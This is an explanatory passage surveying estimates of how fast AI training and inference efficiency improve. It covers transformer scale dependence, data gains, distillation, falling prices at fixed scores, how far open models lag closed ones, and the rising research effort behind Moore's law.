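The formula assumes that all developers working at the same time have equally good methods. But *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute developers need to reach the same capability differs by up to 61×, while the improvements they all share add up to only 7.5× over the period it covers. The researcher Parker Whitfill points out that developers with better methods may also use more compute, which would distort the estimate. Ho calls this objection potentially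 devastating and accepts that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than his own study found.

The formula also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, an assumption that turned out to matter a great deal. Ho and colleagues tried three versions that let the exponents *α* and *β* vary, which predicted the data almost as well as their preferred one. We therefore cannot tell from their data whether the gains depend on scale.

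### The missing efficiency gains

The trend amounts to a gain of about 22,000× between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify which innovations produced it. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one feature at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

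| Newer feature | Compute efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Different response of each unit to its input (SwiGLU, not GeLU) | 1.17× |
| Better way of marking word order (rotary, not sinusoidal) | 1.44× |
| Rescaling the numbers before each step of the network, not after it | 1.87× |
| Simpler form of that rescaling | 1.09× |
| Better schedule for the size of the adjustments during training | Under 1.05× |
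| Better rule for making the adjustments (AdamW, not SGD) | 1.87× |

All these gains are small, and they overlap. Multiplying them, excluding the adjustment rule, gives 3.4×. But when Gundlach and colleagues undid those changes together, the resulting "retro" transformer needed only 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts are not made for it. Testing innovations separately and multiplying the results therefore overestimates the total.

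The whole change from an LSTM to the modern transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at this scale. For improvements they had not tested, Gundlach and colleagues used estimates from other studies. These were 2× for mixture-of-experts models, which divide part of the network into many sections and use only a few of them for each piece of text, 3× for better data, and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into pieces. Multiplied together, the four factors come to about 60×, which leaves a factor of more than 350 unexplained.

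### One discovery that looks like many

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing factor by comparing LSTMs and transformers at several scales. To reach a loss of 5.3, a transformer needs about 10¹⁵ FLOP and an LSTM needs 6.3 times as much. To reach a loss of 4.4, a transformer needs about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP and an LSTM needs 26 times as much. The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent innovation, a method whose compute efficiency gain grows with training compute.

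A power law is a natural way to extend these two points. Every text has some unpredictability that no model can remove. Suppose the rest of the loss falls in proportion to *C*^(−*a*) for transformers and *C*^(−*b*) for LSTMs, where *C* is the training compute. The LSTM then needs more compute than the transformer for the same loss by a factor that grows as *C*^(*a*/*b* − 1). The calculation goes as follows:

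- From 10¹⁵ to 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, compute grows 30-fold and the advantage grows 26/6.3 ≈ 4.1-fold.
- The exponent is therefore ln 4.1/ln 30 ≈ 0.42, which means that *a* is about 1.4 times *b*.
- From 10¹⁵ to 10²³ FLOP, compute grows by a factor of 10⁸, so the advantage grows by about (10⁸)^0.42, or roughly 2,200.
- At 10²³ FLOP the transformer's advantage is then about 6.3 × 2,200, or roughly 14,000×.

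Suppose nobody had any new ideas after 2017 and developers simply trained larger transformers. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that training compute grows 4.2× a year. On this power law, the transformer's advantage over an LSTM would grow by 4.2^0.42 ≈ 1.8× a year, doubling every 14 months. (Their own, fuller fit gives 1.63× a year.) Someone measuring progress against the LSTM would therefore conclude that methods were steadily improving, even though the same models would show no progress when measured against an ordinary transformer.

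A change in how developers divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text worked in a similar way. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. Kaplan's group erred partly because they worked with small models and left some parameters out of the count. The two methods perform about equally well around 10²⁰ FLOP, but Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the newer one reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and almost 10 at 2 × 10²³.

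Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, by 2023, the transformer as people originally scaled it had contributed a gain of 725×, Chinchilla's recipe 3.7× and everything else 2.6×, which multiply to about 6,930×. That is 2.2× a year and leaves only a factor of 3.2 to explain. They attribute close to 90 percent of the gain, counted in doublings, to the scale-dependent changes.

A revised version of the paper halves the total to 3,360×, although the two measured advantages rose to 7.9× and 29×. The extrapolation depends on the ratio between the two measurements, which is now slightly smaller. Repeating the calculation above with the new figures gives an exponent of 0.38 and an advantage of about 9,000× at 10²³ FLOP, down from 14,000×.

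The figure for 10²³ FLOP also requires extrapolating more than a millionfold beyond the LSTM experiments, which stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the two points in the example are only a factor of 30 apart. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. At that scale, the original power law would give an advantage of about 240,000×, but this is unlikely to be tested because it would mean using that much compute to train an LSTM.

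Some evidence suggests that the curve is too steep. It shows the transformer with an advantage of nearly 300× at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, but Gundlach and colleagues cite a separate study that estimates 20–50×. Better settings for the LSTMs may also exist, since almost nobody has tried to scale them and good settings for large transformers took years to find. For example, researchers long thought that SGD, the older adjustment rule in the table above, was inherently bad for transformers, until they found settings that removed most of its disadvantage.

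Other evidence suggests that Gundlach and colleagues underestimated scale dependence. They assumed that mixture-of-experts models save the same factor of 2 at any scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points to two later studies in which the gain grew with compute. One found a gain of 7× at 10²² FLOP, and the other found 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. These results disagree badly, but both suggest that a factor of 2 is too low for large models.

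The claim that some gains depend on scale looks well supported, because the experiments show it directly. The size of those gains in today's models is still mostly guessed. Ho largely accepts the point about scale, although it means his 2024 study measured something different from what most readers thought.

### Byrnes's breakdown

Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core training method have raised efficiency by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He allows up to 3× for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5× for the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and another 2× for tricks they did not test. These multiply to 9×. Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who says he has never trained a language model, and he published the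 breakdown partly to get corrections.

He puts everything else in separate categories. One is optimization for particular hardware, such as arranging calculations so that chips spend less time waiting for data. This can save perhaps 20× compared with a careless first attempt, but the savings are limited because a chip cannot be busy more than 100 percent of the time. Engineers also have to redo the work for each new generation of chips. Better data is another category, and so are methods that let a model handle longer texts, though he does not estimate the value of those methods.

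He checks this picture against a rerun of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI trained in 2019 for about $43,000. In 2026 Karpathy matched its score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, nearly 600 times less. That is a halving of the cost every nine months. Byrnes suggests that the saving might break down like this:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better core methods | 5× |
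| Optimization for the hardware | 2.5× |
| Better data | 8× |
| All together | 600× |

Without the cheaper hardware, the saving is 100×, or 1.9× a year. Only the hardware factor comes from a measured trend (a 30 percent improvement a year for seven years). Byrnes chose the others because they seemed plausible and multiplied to the right total, so the rerun shows that his account is possible but does not confirm it. Even the hardware factor is uncertain, since Gundlach separately calculated that the price of a chip's maximum computing speed fell 11-fold between 2019 and 2024 alone. If that figure is right, the other improvements together saved only about 55×.

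Several readers objected to parts of this account:

- One listed the share of their chips' maximum speed that large training runs had achieved. It was 30 percent in 2019, 46 percent in 2022 and between 38 and 55 percent in 2024 and 2025. On these figures, optimization has saved less than a factor of 2. Byrnes replied by rewriting that category to stress how much work it takes just to keep the share constant as developers connect more chips.
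- The same reader thought that Byrnes had relied too heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, who tested about six innovations when the field has produced more than forty. A newer adjustment rule called Muon might save a factor of 2 by itself. Gundlach answered that his team knew about these innovations, but that most of them came after mid-2023, when the period they were trying to explain ends.
- Another doubted that Ho and colleagues had really mistaken larger models for better methods. Their data include models of many sizes from the same years, so the formula should in principle be able to separate the effect of size from that of the date. But the reader conceded that size and date are strongly correlated in the data, which makes the result very noisy.

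Byrnes also disputes a higher figure from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that better methods were worth about 4× a year. Over seven years that would compound to about 16,000×, which Byrnes finds implausible. He suspects double counting. A company that buys more chips may find that they work together less efficiently. If it then fixes the problem, it might count the fix as a better method, even though the fix only makes the extra chips as useful as the old ones. Some readers replied that Amodei was describing the current pace and had not said that progress was that fast in earlier years.

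### Speed contests

Estimates from published models mix many changes together. Public speed contests are easier to interpret because they fix the model's size, its training text and the loss it has to reach. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which began in 2024, contestants race to reach a loss of 3.28 on eight NVIDIA H100 chips, using a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2. Every record comes with its code and a training log.

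Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates from these records that methods improved by 1.61× a year between 2019 and 2026, or about 30× in total. Changes to the network's design contributed the most, according to a classification that Claude made and Gundlach spot-checked. Nearly all of the gain since 2024 came from needing fewer FLOP. Better use of the hardware contributed only a factor of 1.1, though the contest's starting code was already highly optimized.

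To see what optimization had contributed before then, Gundlach looked at a 2024 run in which Karpathy trained a model matching the largest version of GPT-2 for $672. Gundlach attributes a factor of about 10 in the fall in cost to cheaper hardware and 3 to needing fewer FLOP, mainly because of better data. That leaves a little over 2 for better use of the hardware, which is close to Byrnes's 2.5, but Gundlach warns that some of the inputs could be wrong by a factor of four.

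A contest with a fixed target also rewards tricks that work only for that target, and the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the record-breaking changes are unlikely to work in larger models. But when contestants applied the methods to a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gains were only slightly smaller. None of the contest's innovations has a gain that clearly keeps growing with scale, as the transformer's does.

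For 2019 to 2023, the laboratory experiments by Gundlach and colleagues predict a gain of only 2.85×, while the contest records imply 6.8×. Gundlach thinks the difference is partly due to contestants tuning their models to the target, but that his team probably also overlooked some innovations from those years.

### How much of the gain is better data?

The contests deliberately leave out improvements in training text. The post *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* presents the researcher Beren Millidge's argument that forecasters use "algorithmic progress" for whatever remains after they account for compute, and that most of it is better data. Early language models learned from barely filtered web pages. Developers now filter their text heavily, pay experts to write more, and generate some with other models. Ho notes that Surge AI, a company that supplies such data, had revenue of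 more than $1 billion by August 2025, and developers would be unlikely to pay so much if the data did not help.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. The earliest pair was GPT-2's recipe and OpenWebText, which contains web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest was OLMo-2's recipe and UltraFineWeb, a carefully filtered collection. They trained models on all 49 combinations of recipe and text and scored them on ten fairly easy sets of questions.

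At 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while replacing the recipe cut it by only 3.7. The two improvements seemed mostly independent in their effects on test scores, with separate effects of recipe and data explaining 88 percent of the variation. But their compute savings overlapped a lot. Changing both together gave a gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 44×. Gundlach and colleagues found the same problem when they added up separate innovations.

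Patel and Han caution that strict filtering helps large models less than small ones. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from training only on the best text. A large one can also learn from mediocre text, and strict filtering would leave it with so little data that it would have to train on the same pages many times. Forethought cites a study which found that the benefit of filtering shrinks with scale until it is best not to filter at all. Many changes to the training recipe are also worth more than their efficiency gain alone, because they keep very large runs from failing or make them affordable.

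Gundlach doubts that higher-quality text is the main reason for the data gains since GPT-2. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a fairly small collection of text, repeated perhaps ten times or more, while later reruns used each page once. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from using more text with less repetition. He guesses that higher quality accounts for a 2–4× gain when the amount of text is held constant.

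The importance of data also depends on how we measure progress. Ho and colleagues used the loss on fixed collections of text, and Byrnes thinks that better training data lowers this loss only slightly. If so, data cannot explain much of the 22,000×, even if Patel and Han are right about test questions. Training on educational web pages, for example, may improve a model's answers to school-style questions much more than its predictions of an ordinary newspaper article. So the argument that most progress came from the transformer and the argument that most of it came from data are partly about different kinds of progress.

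### Comparing the estimates

| Estimate | Period | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–23 | Loss, in models of all sizes | 2.7× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–23 | Loss, as training compute grows | 2.2×, revised to 2.1× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–23 | Loss, with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.6× |
| Gundlach | 2019–26 | Loss, with size and text fixed | 1.6× |
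| Gundlach | 2019–26 | The same, plus a rough allowance for data | 2.2× |
| Patel and Han | 2019–25 | Test questions, at up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.6× |

Three of the estimates for small models come out at 1.6× a year, but this is mostly a coincidence, because they measure different kinds of improvement. The gain at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 155× over eleven years, comes mainly from the switch to the transformer. The speed contests start after that switch and don't count gains from data, while most of the gain that Patel and Han found comes from data. Combining all three kinds of improvement over the same period would probably give a total higher than 1.6× a year, but it's hard to say how much higher because they overlap.

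The difference between 1.6× and 2.2× in the two results from Gundlach and colleagues has a clearer meaning. They describe the same innovations, and the higher rate includes the extra gain from using them in ever larger models. A forecaster who expects training compute to keep growing should use something like the higher rate. If compute stopped growing, the lower rate would be a better guide, and even that may be too high, because it includes the transformer, which developers can adopt only once. (This is also why scale dependence matters for predicting what AI systems could achieve by doing AI research on a fixed supply of chips.)

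A later estimate is in the same range. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates, one from the falling cost of running models and three from training. The pooled estimate is 2.5× a year, with a range from 1.5× to 7.5×. Pooling reduces random error but cannot remove a bias shared by the training estimates, such as the confusion between date and scale.

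### Gains after pretraining

Nearly all of these figures cover pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and can turn it into a reasoning model. A common method is to have the model attempt problems whose answers a program can check, then reinforce whatever led to correct answers. Much of the recent improvement in AI has come from this stage, so estimates that leave it out are probably too low for current models.

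In 2025 Ho and Arden Berg estimated that the shift to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes the shift as being as big an improvement as the transformer, at least on some tests. That comparison depends on scale, because under the power law above the transformer's advantage is already 10× at about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, a tiny amount by today's standards. Reasoning models also write much more before they answer, so part of the saving in training is offset by extra computing every time someone uses them.

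Nobody has measured a yearly rate of improvement for post-training, and a single shift worth 10× isn't enough to calculate one. Ho says that developers have published too little about how much compute they spend on post-training. It is also unknown how the gains change with scale. Forethought considers it likely that they grow, because a model that never solves a problem produces no successful attempts for training to reinforce, and small models trained this way stop improving much sooner than large ones. But there is no experiment for post-training like the one that compared transformers with LSTMs.

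Ho nonetheless guesses that, across all stages of training, the compute needed for a given capability falls by about 10× a year. He gives an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 50×, and says his answer might change from one day to the next. One of his reasons is that gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model from 2025, does much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge after about the same amount of training compute. But that comparison implies a fall of only 2–5× a year.

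Ho also gives a good reason to doubt his own figure. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, came out almost six years apart. At 10× a year, methods would have become nearly a million times more efficient over that period, even though the two designs are not very different. He thinks better data and scale-dependent gains could explain much of this, but he is not convinced that the two together are enough. Much more evidence supports the lower part of his range than the middle, and most of it comes from pretraining. The case for rates near 10× depends mainly on how much post-training has added, which outsiders cannot yet measure.

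## How fast does an AI capability become cheap and small after it first appears?

Chip makers tracked miniaturisation by the size and price of a transistor. The equivalent for AI is to fix a level of performance, such as a test score, and track the price, model size or hardware needed to reach it. AI capabilities have become cheaper and smaller much faster than transistors did, although estimates range from about 3× to 60× a year depending on the measure.

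### GPT-4 on a gaming card

Epoch AI lists the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 with 1.8 trillion parameters. This is an outside estimate, because OpenAI did not publish the number. Gemma 2 27B, which Google released a year later, has 27 billion, about 66 times fewer. It scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (36 percent against 31), and on LM Arena, where people choose between two models' answers (1,286 points against 1,275).

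At about four bits per parameter, GPT-4 would take up roughly 970 gigabytes, as much memory as 40 of the best gaming graphics cards of the time. Gemma fits on one. The size needed for these scores therefore halved about every two months, whereas the price of a transistor took almost two years to halve. (The first version of GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so the full wait was 15 months.)

Reasoning models shrank even sooner. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. Less than eight months later, Qwen3 30B-A3B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that runs on one gaming card, scored 53. But it scored 71 percent on GPQA Diamond, against 75 for o1, so matching o1 on one measure does not mean the smaller model can do everything o1 can.

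### The price of a fixed score

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run three tests between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens (pieces of text) each model read and wrote by the lowest price available at the time. The token count matters because reasoning models write so many.

They then fitted this equation to the results of each test:

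log(price) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × log(*s*/(1 − *s*)) + *β*₂*t*

Here *s* is the model's score as a fraction, *t* is the date, and *β*₂ gives the rate at which the price changes for a fixed score. The main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

| Test | Yearly fall in price, all models | Open-weight models only | Open-weight, after cheaper hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
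| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3× | 4.6× | 3.2× |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7× | 4.7× | 3.3× |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7× | Too few models | Too few models |

The open-weight column is meant to remove the effect of competition. Open-weight models have published parameters, so any company can sell access to them, which keeps profit margins low. Gundlach and colleagues then divided by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper chips, which leaves about 3× a year for better models and methods.

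That division probably removes slightly too much. It relies on Rahman's finding that performance per dollar improves by 30 percent a year, a factor of 1.3. Dividing by 1.3 would leave about 3.5×, a small change compared with the 90 percent confidence interval for GPQA Diamond of 1.5× to 6.8×.

The choice of models matters more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2× a year, a smaller drop than cheaper hardware alone would produce. They suggest that many developers were aiming for speed or for abilities the test does not measure. The 3× figure therefore applies to the best-value models on the market, the ones a buyer who shops around would choose.

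Prices also fell faster for high scores than for low ones, by 31× a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7× in the lowest. Prices may fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a given score and more slowly later, in which case extrapolating the early rate for several years would overstate the decline. Or methods such as distillation may help more at high scores, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest. The data cover nineteen months, which is too short a period to distinguish between these explanations.

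An earlier Epoch AI study found that the price per token was falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures to counting the extra tokens that newer models use, starting a year later, and including almost ten times as many models per test.

### How a model gets smaller

Distillation trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student can learn from worked answers to exactly the kind of question it will face, and ordinary web pages seldom contain such answers. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT as an early example, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the training compute. The 3 percent figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

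The Chinese company DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to train several smaller models. Ho gives their scores in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026):

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME (harder mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
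| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept 86 percent of R1's score on the easier mathematics but only 47 percent of its score on the science questions. How far a model can shrink therefore depends on which capability it must keep. Ho guesses that distillation can cut compute several-fold for a broad range of abilities, and by far more for a narrow one. He would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range.

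Developers can also store each parameter in fewer bits. An RTX 5090, NVIDIA's best gaming card of 2025, has 32 gigabytes of memory. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, about 9 of those go to the text being processed and other overheads, and the rest can hold about 11 billion parameters at 16 bits each, or about 40 billion at four. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) reports that the best model that could run on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory scored 10 on the Artificial Analysis index in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026. The newer model used only about two bits for many of its parameters.

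Sparse models, the mixture-of-experts designs described earlier, need less arithmetic but not less memory. Qwen3 30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token but needs all 31 billion in memory. Sparse designs therefore reduce the price of running a model more than they reduce the hardware it needs. Gundlach and colleagues found that sparse models offered the best value at medium and high scores among open-weight models, while ordinary "dense" models were cheaper at the lowest scores. The sparse models were also newer, so some of their advantage may come from other improvements.

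### Can distillation keep shrinking models?

Precision cannot go below one bit, but Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that distillation can keep producing gains because each new generation of large models provides better teachers. The small models trained on their outputs improve and soon reach scores that used to require a large model. He thinks this is the main reason for the 3× yearly fall.

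The opposing argument is that distillation shrinks models by a fixed factor. If a distilled model always needs a fifth of the parameters of an ordinary model with the same score, adopting distillation makes models five times smaller once, and any further shrinking must come from something else. Byrnes is right only if a better teacher produces a better student of the same size.

DeepSeek's results show that a very small student model cannot reproduce all of its teacher's abilities, so at some point a better teacher must stop helping. They don't show where that point is, because all the students had the same teacher. Models that run on a 128-gigabyte laptop improved steadily, which fits Byrnes's account, but developers were also improving their data and designs over those two years. A direct test would be to train students of one size with several generations of teachers. Even if Byrnes is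 right, the small models' gains would fade soon after the large models stopped improving.

Tadepalli notes that the 3× figure is close to the rate at which pretraining has become more efficient, and treats the two as agreeing measurements of the same progress. If Byrnes is right, the two rates have different causes and their similarity is mostly a coincidence, so the 3× figure is weaker confirmation of the pretraining estimate.

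### Catching up in training compute

The training compute needed to match an existing capability seems to be falling even faster. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, estimates that it fell by 16× to 60× a year between 2023 and 2025. This is catch-up progress, whereas most of the training estimates in the previous section, at 1.5× to 3× a year, try to measure how much the methods themselves have improved.

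The author used the direct approach described in the previous section. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, he fitted a trend line to the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. The median rate was 16× a year. Averaging the rates on a logarithmic scale, with more weight on those he judged most reliable, gave 57× a year.

Two Alibaba models illustrate the trend. Qwen3 30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. That is equivalent to about a 40-fold reduction in training compute per year. However, the newer model cost more to use, because its price per token was similar and its answers were far longer.

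A reader objected that the result was driven by a few inefficient models, mainly Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods. When an inefficient model is the first to reach a score, progress looks very fast once a more efficient model matches it. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same band of scores as Grok 3 about a week later with much less compute, but methods are very unlikely to have improved that much in a week.

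In a repeat of the analysis without the two models, the average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, and the reader agreed that those models were not the main cause. But the rates for individual scores ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year, which the reader still took as a sign that the method was unreliable. The compute figures also mostly leave out post-training and the training of any teacher models.

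The overall MIRI estimate is 20× a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 200× that allows for much of this uncertainty. The critic agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up progress and predicted a fall of about 13× for the year to September 2026. The evidence supports a rate well above 3×, but it is too noisy to distinguish 10× from 60×.

### How far behind are the followers?

The lag between the best models and small models that match them can be measured in months, without estimating anyone's training compute. In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models overall with the best that fit on one gaming graphics card, and found average lags of 6 to 12 months across four measures. On LM Arena, the small models were gaining 125 points a year, compared with 80 for the best models overall.

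Epoch AI found that, from January to May 2026, open-weight models of any size lagged closed models by an average of four months. In this measure, an open model has caught up once it is no longer clearly worse than a closed one. If it has to score higher, the lag is six months.

*How far behind are open models?* finds that how far open models lag behind closed ones depends on whether developers can see the test questions. It records when closed and open models first passed a series of scores on 17 tests. The table compares its results with those from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and from AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute.

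| Source | Capability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average over many tests | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
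| AISI, 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, similarly found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

The longer lag on private tests suggests that open-model developers tune their models to public tests, so the lag in real work may be closer to the private-test figures. But some private tests exaggerate the lag. OpenAI has access to most of the problems in one of them, and testers often run open models through outside companies whose faulty set-ups can lower the scores. Open models can also match closed models on tests well before they are as useful. DeepSeek's R1 caught up with o1-preview on several tests in about four months, yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They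 consider the newer open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that people pay Anthropic for.

It is unclear whether the lag is growing. Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four, and the gap on the 17 tests has widened since January 2025, but AISI's estimate for cybersecurity has fallen from 6–10 months.

### Could secrecy slow the followers?

Followers depend partly on methods that spread from the leading companies. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, model what happens when a follower's budget stays fixed while the leader spends more every year. In their model, better chips and shared methods make "effective compute" grow exponentially for both, but the leader's grows faster.

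Suppose the follower's effective compute triples each year and the leader's grows twelvefold. The follower then needs ln 12/ln 3 ≈ 2.3 years to match the leader's first year of growth, and 6.8 years to match its first three. If secrecy reduced the follower's growth to 1.5× a year, matching the leader's first year would take about six years.

Even so, the gap in scores eventually closes on any measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, because both models approach the ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues show that secrecy delays this but prevents it only if shared progress stops completely. On a measure without a ceiling, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log log *C*, where *C* is effective compute. METR's time horizon appears to grow much faster than that. The same two models could therefore become almost equal at four-minute tasks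 while the gap between the longest tasks they can do keeps growing.

The measured lags have not grown nearly as fast as in the example, presumably because real followers have also increased their budgets and can learn from the leaders' outputs. Ho guesses that the compute gap between American and Chinese companies has not changed much. Leading companies could make copying harder by not releasing their best models. They already withhold some, so comparisons between released models may understate the lag.

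### Why catching up is faster than leading

A follower knows that the goal is achievable and often roughly how someone achieved it. Ho points out that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several companies released their own reasoning models within months of o1. Epoch AI estimates, speculatively, that R1 needed about a tenth of o1's training compute.

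Followers can also train their models on the outputs of a better model, which the leader doesn't have. The first model to reach a level of capability is often inefficient, so some of the later saving comes from removing waste. These advantages help others match a capability cheaply, but they help the leader much less in reaching the next one.

The cost of the best available performance has been rising. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the top-scoring model on their three tests became 3× to 18× more expensive each year. On GPQA Diamond, the models that offered the best value improved about half as fast when the researchers held the price constant.

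The rate of catch-up helps forecast how soon a capability will spread, but it is little help in predicting when a new one will appear, just as no price curve could have predicted the transistor. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes in his newsletter, Interconnects, that costs fall hugely once an open model can do a given task, while the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

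The rate at which prices fall can help predict when something will happen if cost is the only obstacle. If a model can already do a job for $1,000 and the price falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, the job will cost $1 in three to four and a half years.

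## What keeps the improvements coming, and when do they run out?

Extending a price trend by three or four years assumes that engineers will keep finding ways to cut the price. Chip makers kept their trend going for half a century, but each doubling took more research than the one before. Some software stopped improving much sooner because it reached a limit that more research could not raise. AI may follow a different course, since AI systems now do some of the research that improves AI.

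### The growing effort behind Moore's law

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that doubling the density of computer chips had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density kept doubling about every two years, so the increase in research effort could not be seen from chip density alone.

Nobody counted the people working on denser chips, so Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated the number from spending, as they explain in an earlier version of the study (2017). They added up the research budgets of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, then divided the total by the average income of American men with college degrees. The result is the number of researchers that this much money could have hired, although some of it went on equipment and materials. That number rose 18-fold between 1971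 and 2014, a little over four doublings, or about one every ten years. The industry therefore doubled its research effort once for every five doublings of density.

The estimate of an 18-fold rise in research effort depends on which research counts. Intel does research on much besides smaller transistors, and the share of its patents that concern semiconductors fell from 75 percent in 1970 to 8 percent in 2010. When Bloom and colleagues counted each company's research budget only in proportion to its share of such patents, effort rose 8-fold. When they counted the whole budgets of specialist chip companies and gave less weight to conglomerates, it rose 26-fold. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold rise, but Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the growth of one company. Researchers may also duplicate each other's work. If useful effort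 grows only as the ¾ power of the number of researchers, the 18-fold rise shrinks to about 9-fold.

The main objection is to how Bloom and colleagues measure research output. They treat a constant percentage improvement as a constant output of ideas, so a team that doubled transistor density in 2014 counts as having achieved as much as one that doubled it in 1971. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* calls this a rather odd baseline, because each doubling is a far bigger step than the one before. With a doubling every two years, the last one before 2014 added about 1.5 million times as many transistors to each square millimetre as the first one after 1971. Measured by transistors added, each researcher became more than 80,000 times as productive.

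Bloom and colleagues partly accept this objection, and say that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. That is the right question for forecasters, because they want to know what it takes to keep a doubling time constant. But the objection means that the factor of 18 is not evidence that the industry is running out of ideas.

We can use their model to estimate what would have happened without the extra researchers. It sets the yearly growth rate of density *A* equal to *αS*/*A*^*β*, where *S* is research effort, *α* is a constant and *β* measures how quickly further improvement gets harder. For chips, *β* is about 0.2, and the growth rate in 1971 was about 0.35. If *S* had stayed at its 1971 level, density would have grown by a factor of (1 + 0.2 × 0.35 × 43)^(1/0.2), or about 1,000, by 2014, compared with an actual factor of about three million.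 Roughly ten of the 21 or so doublings would still have happened, but the doubling time would have lengthened from two years to eight by 2014.

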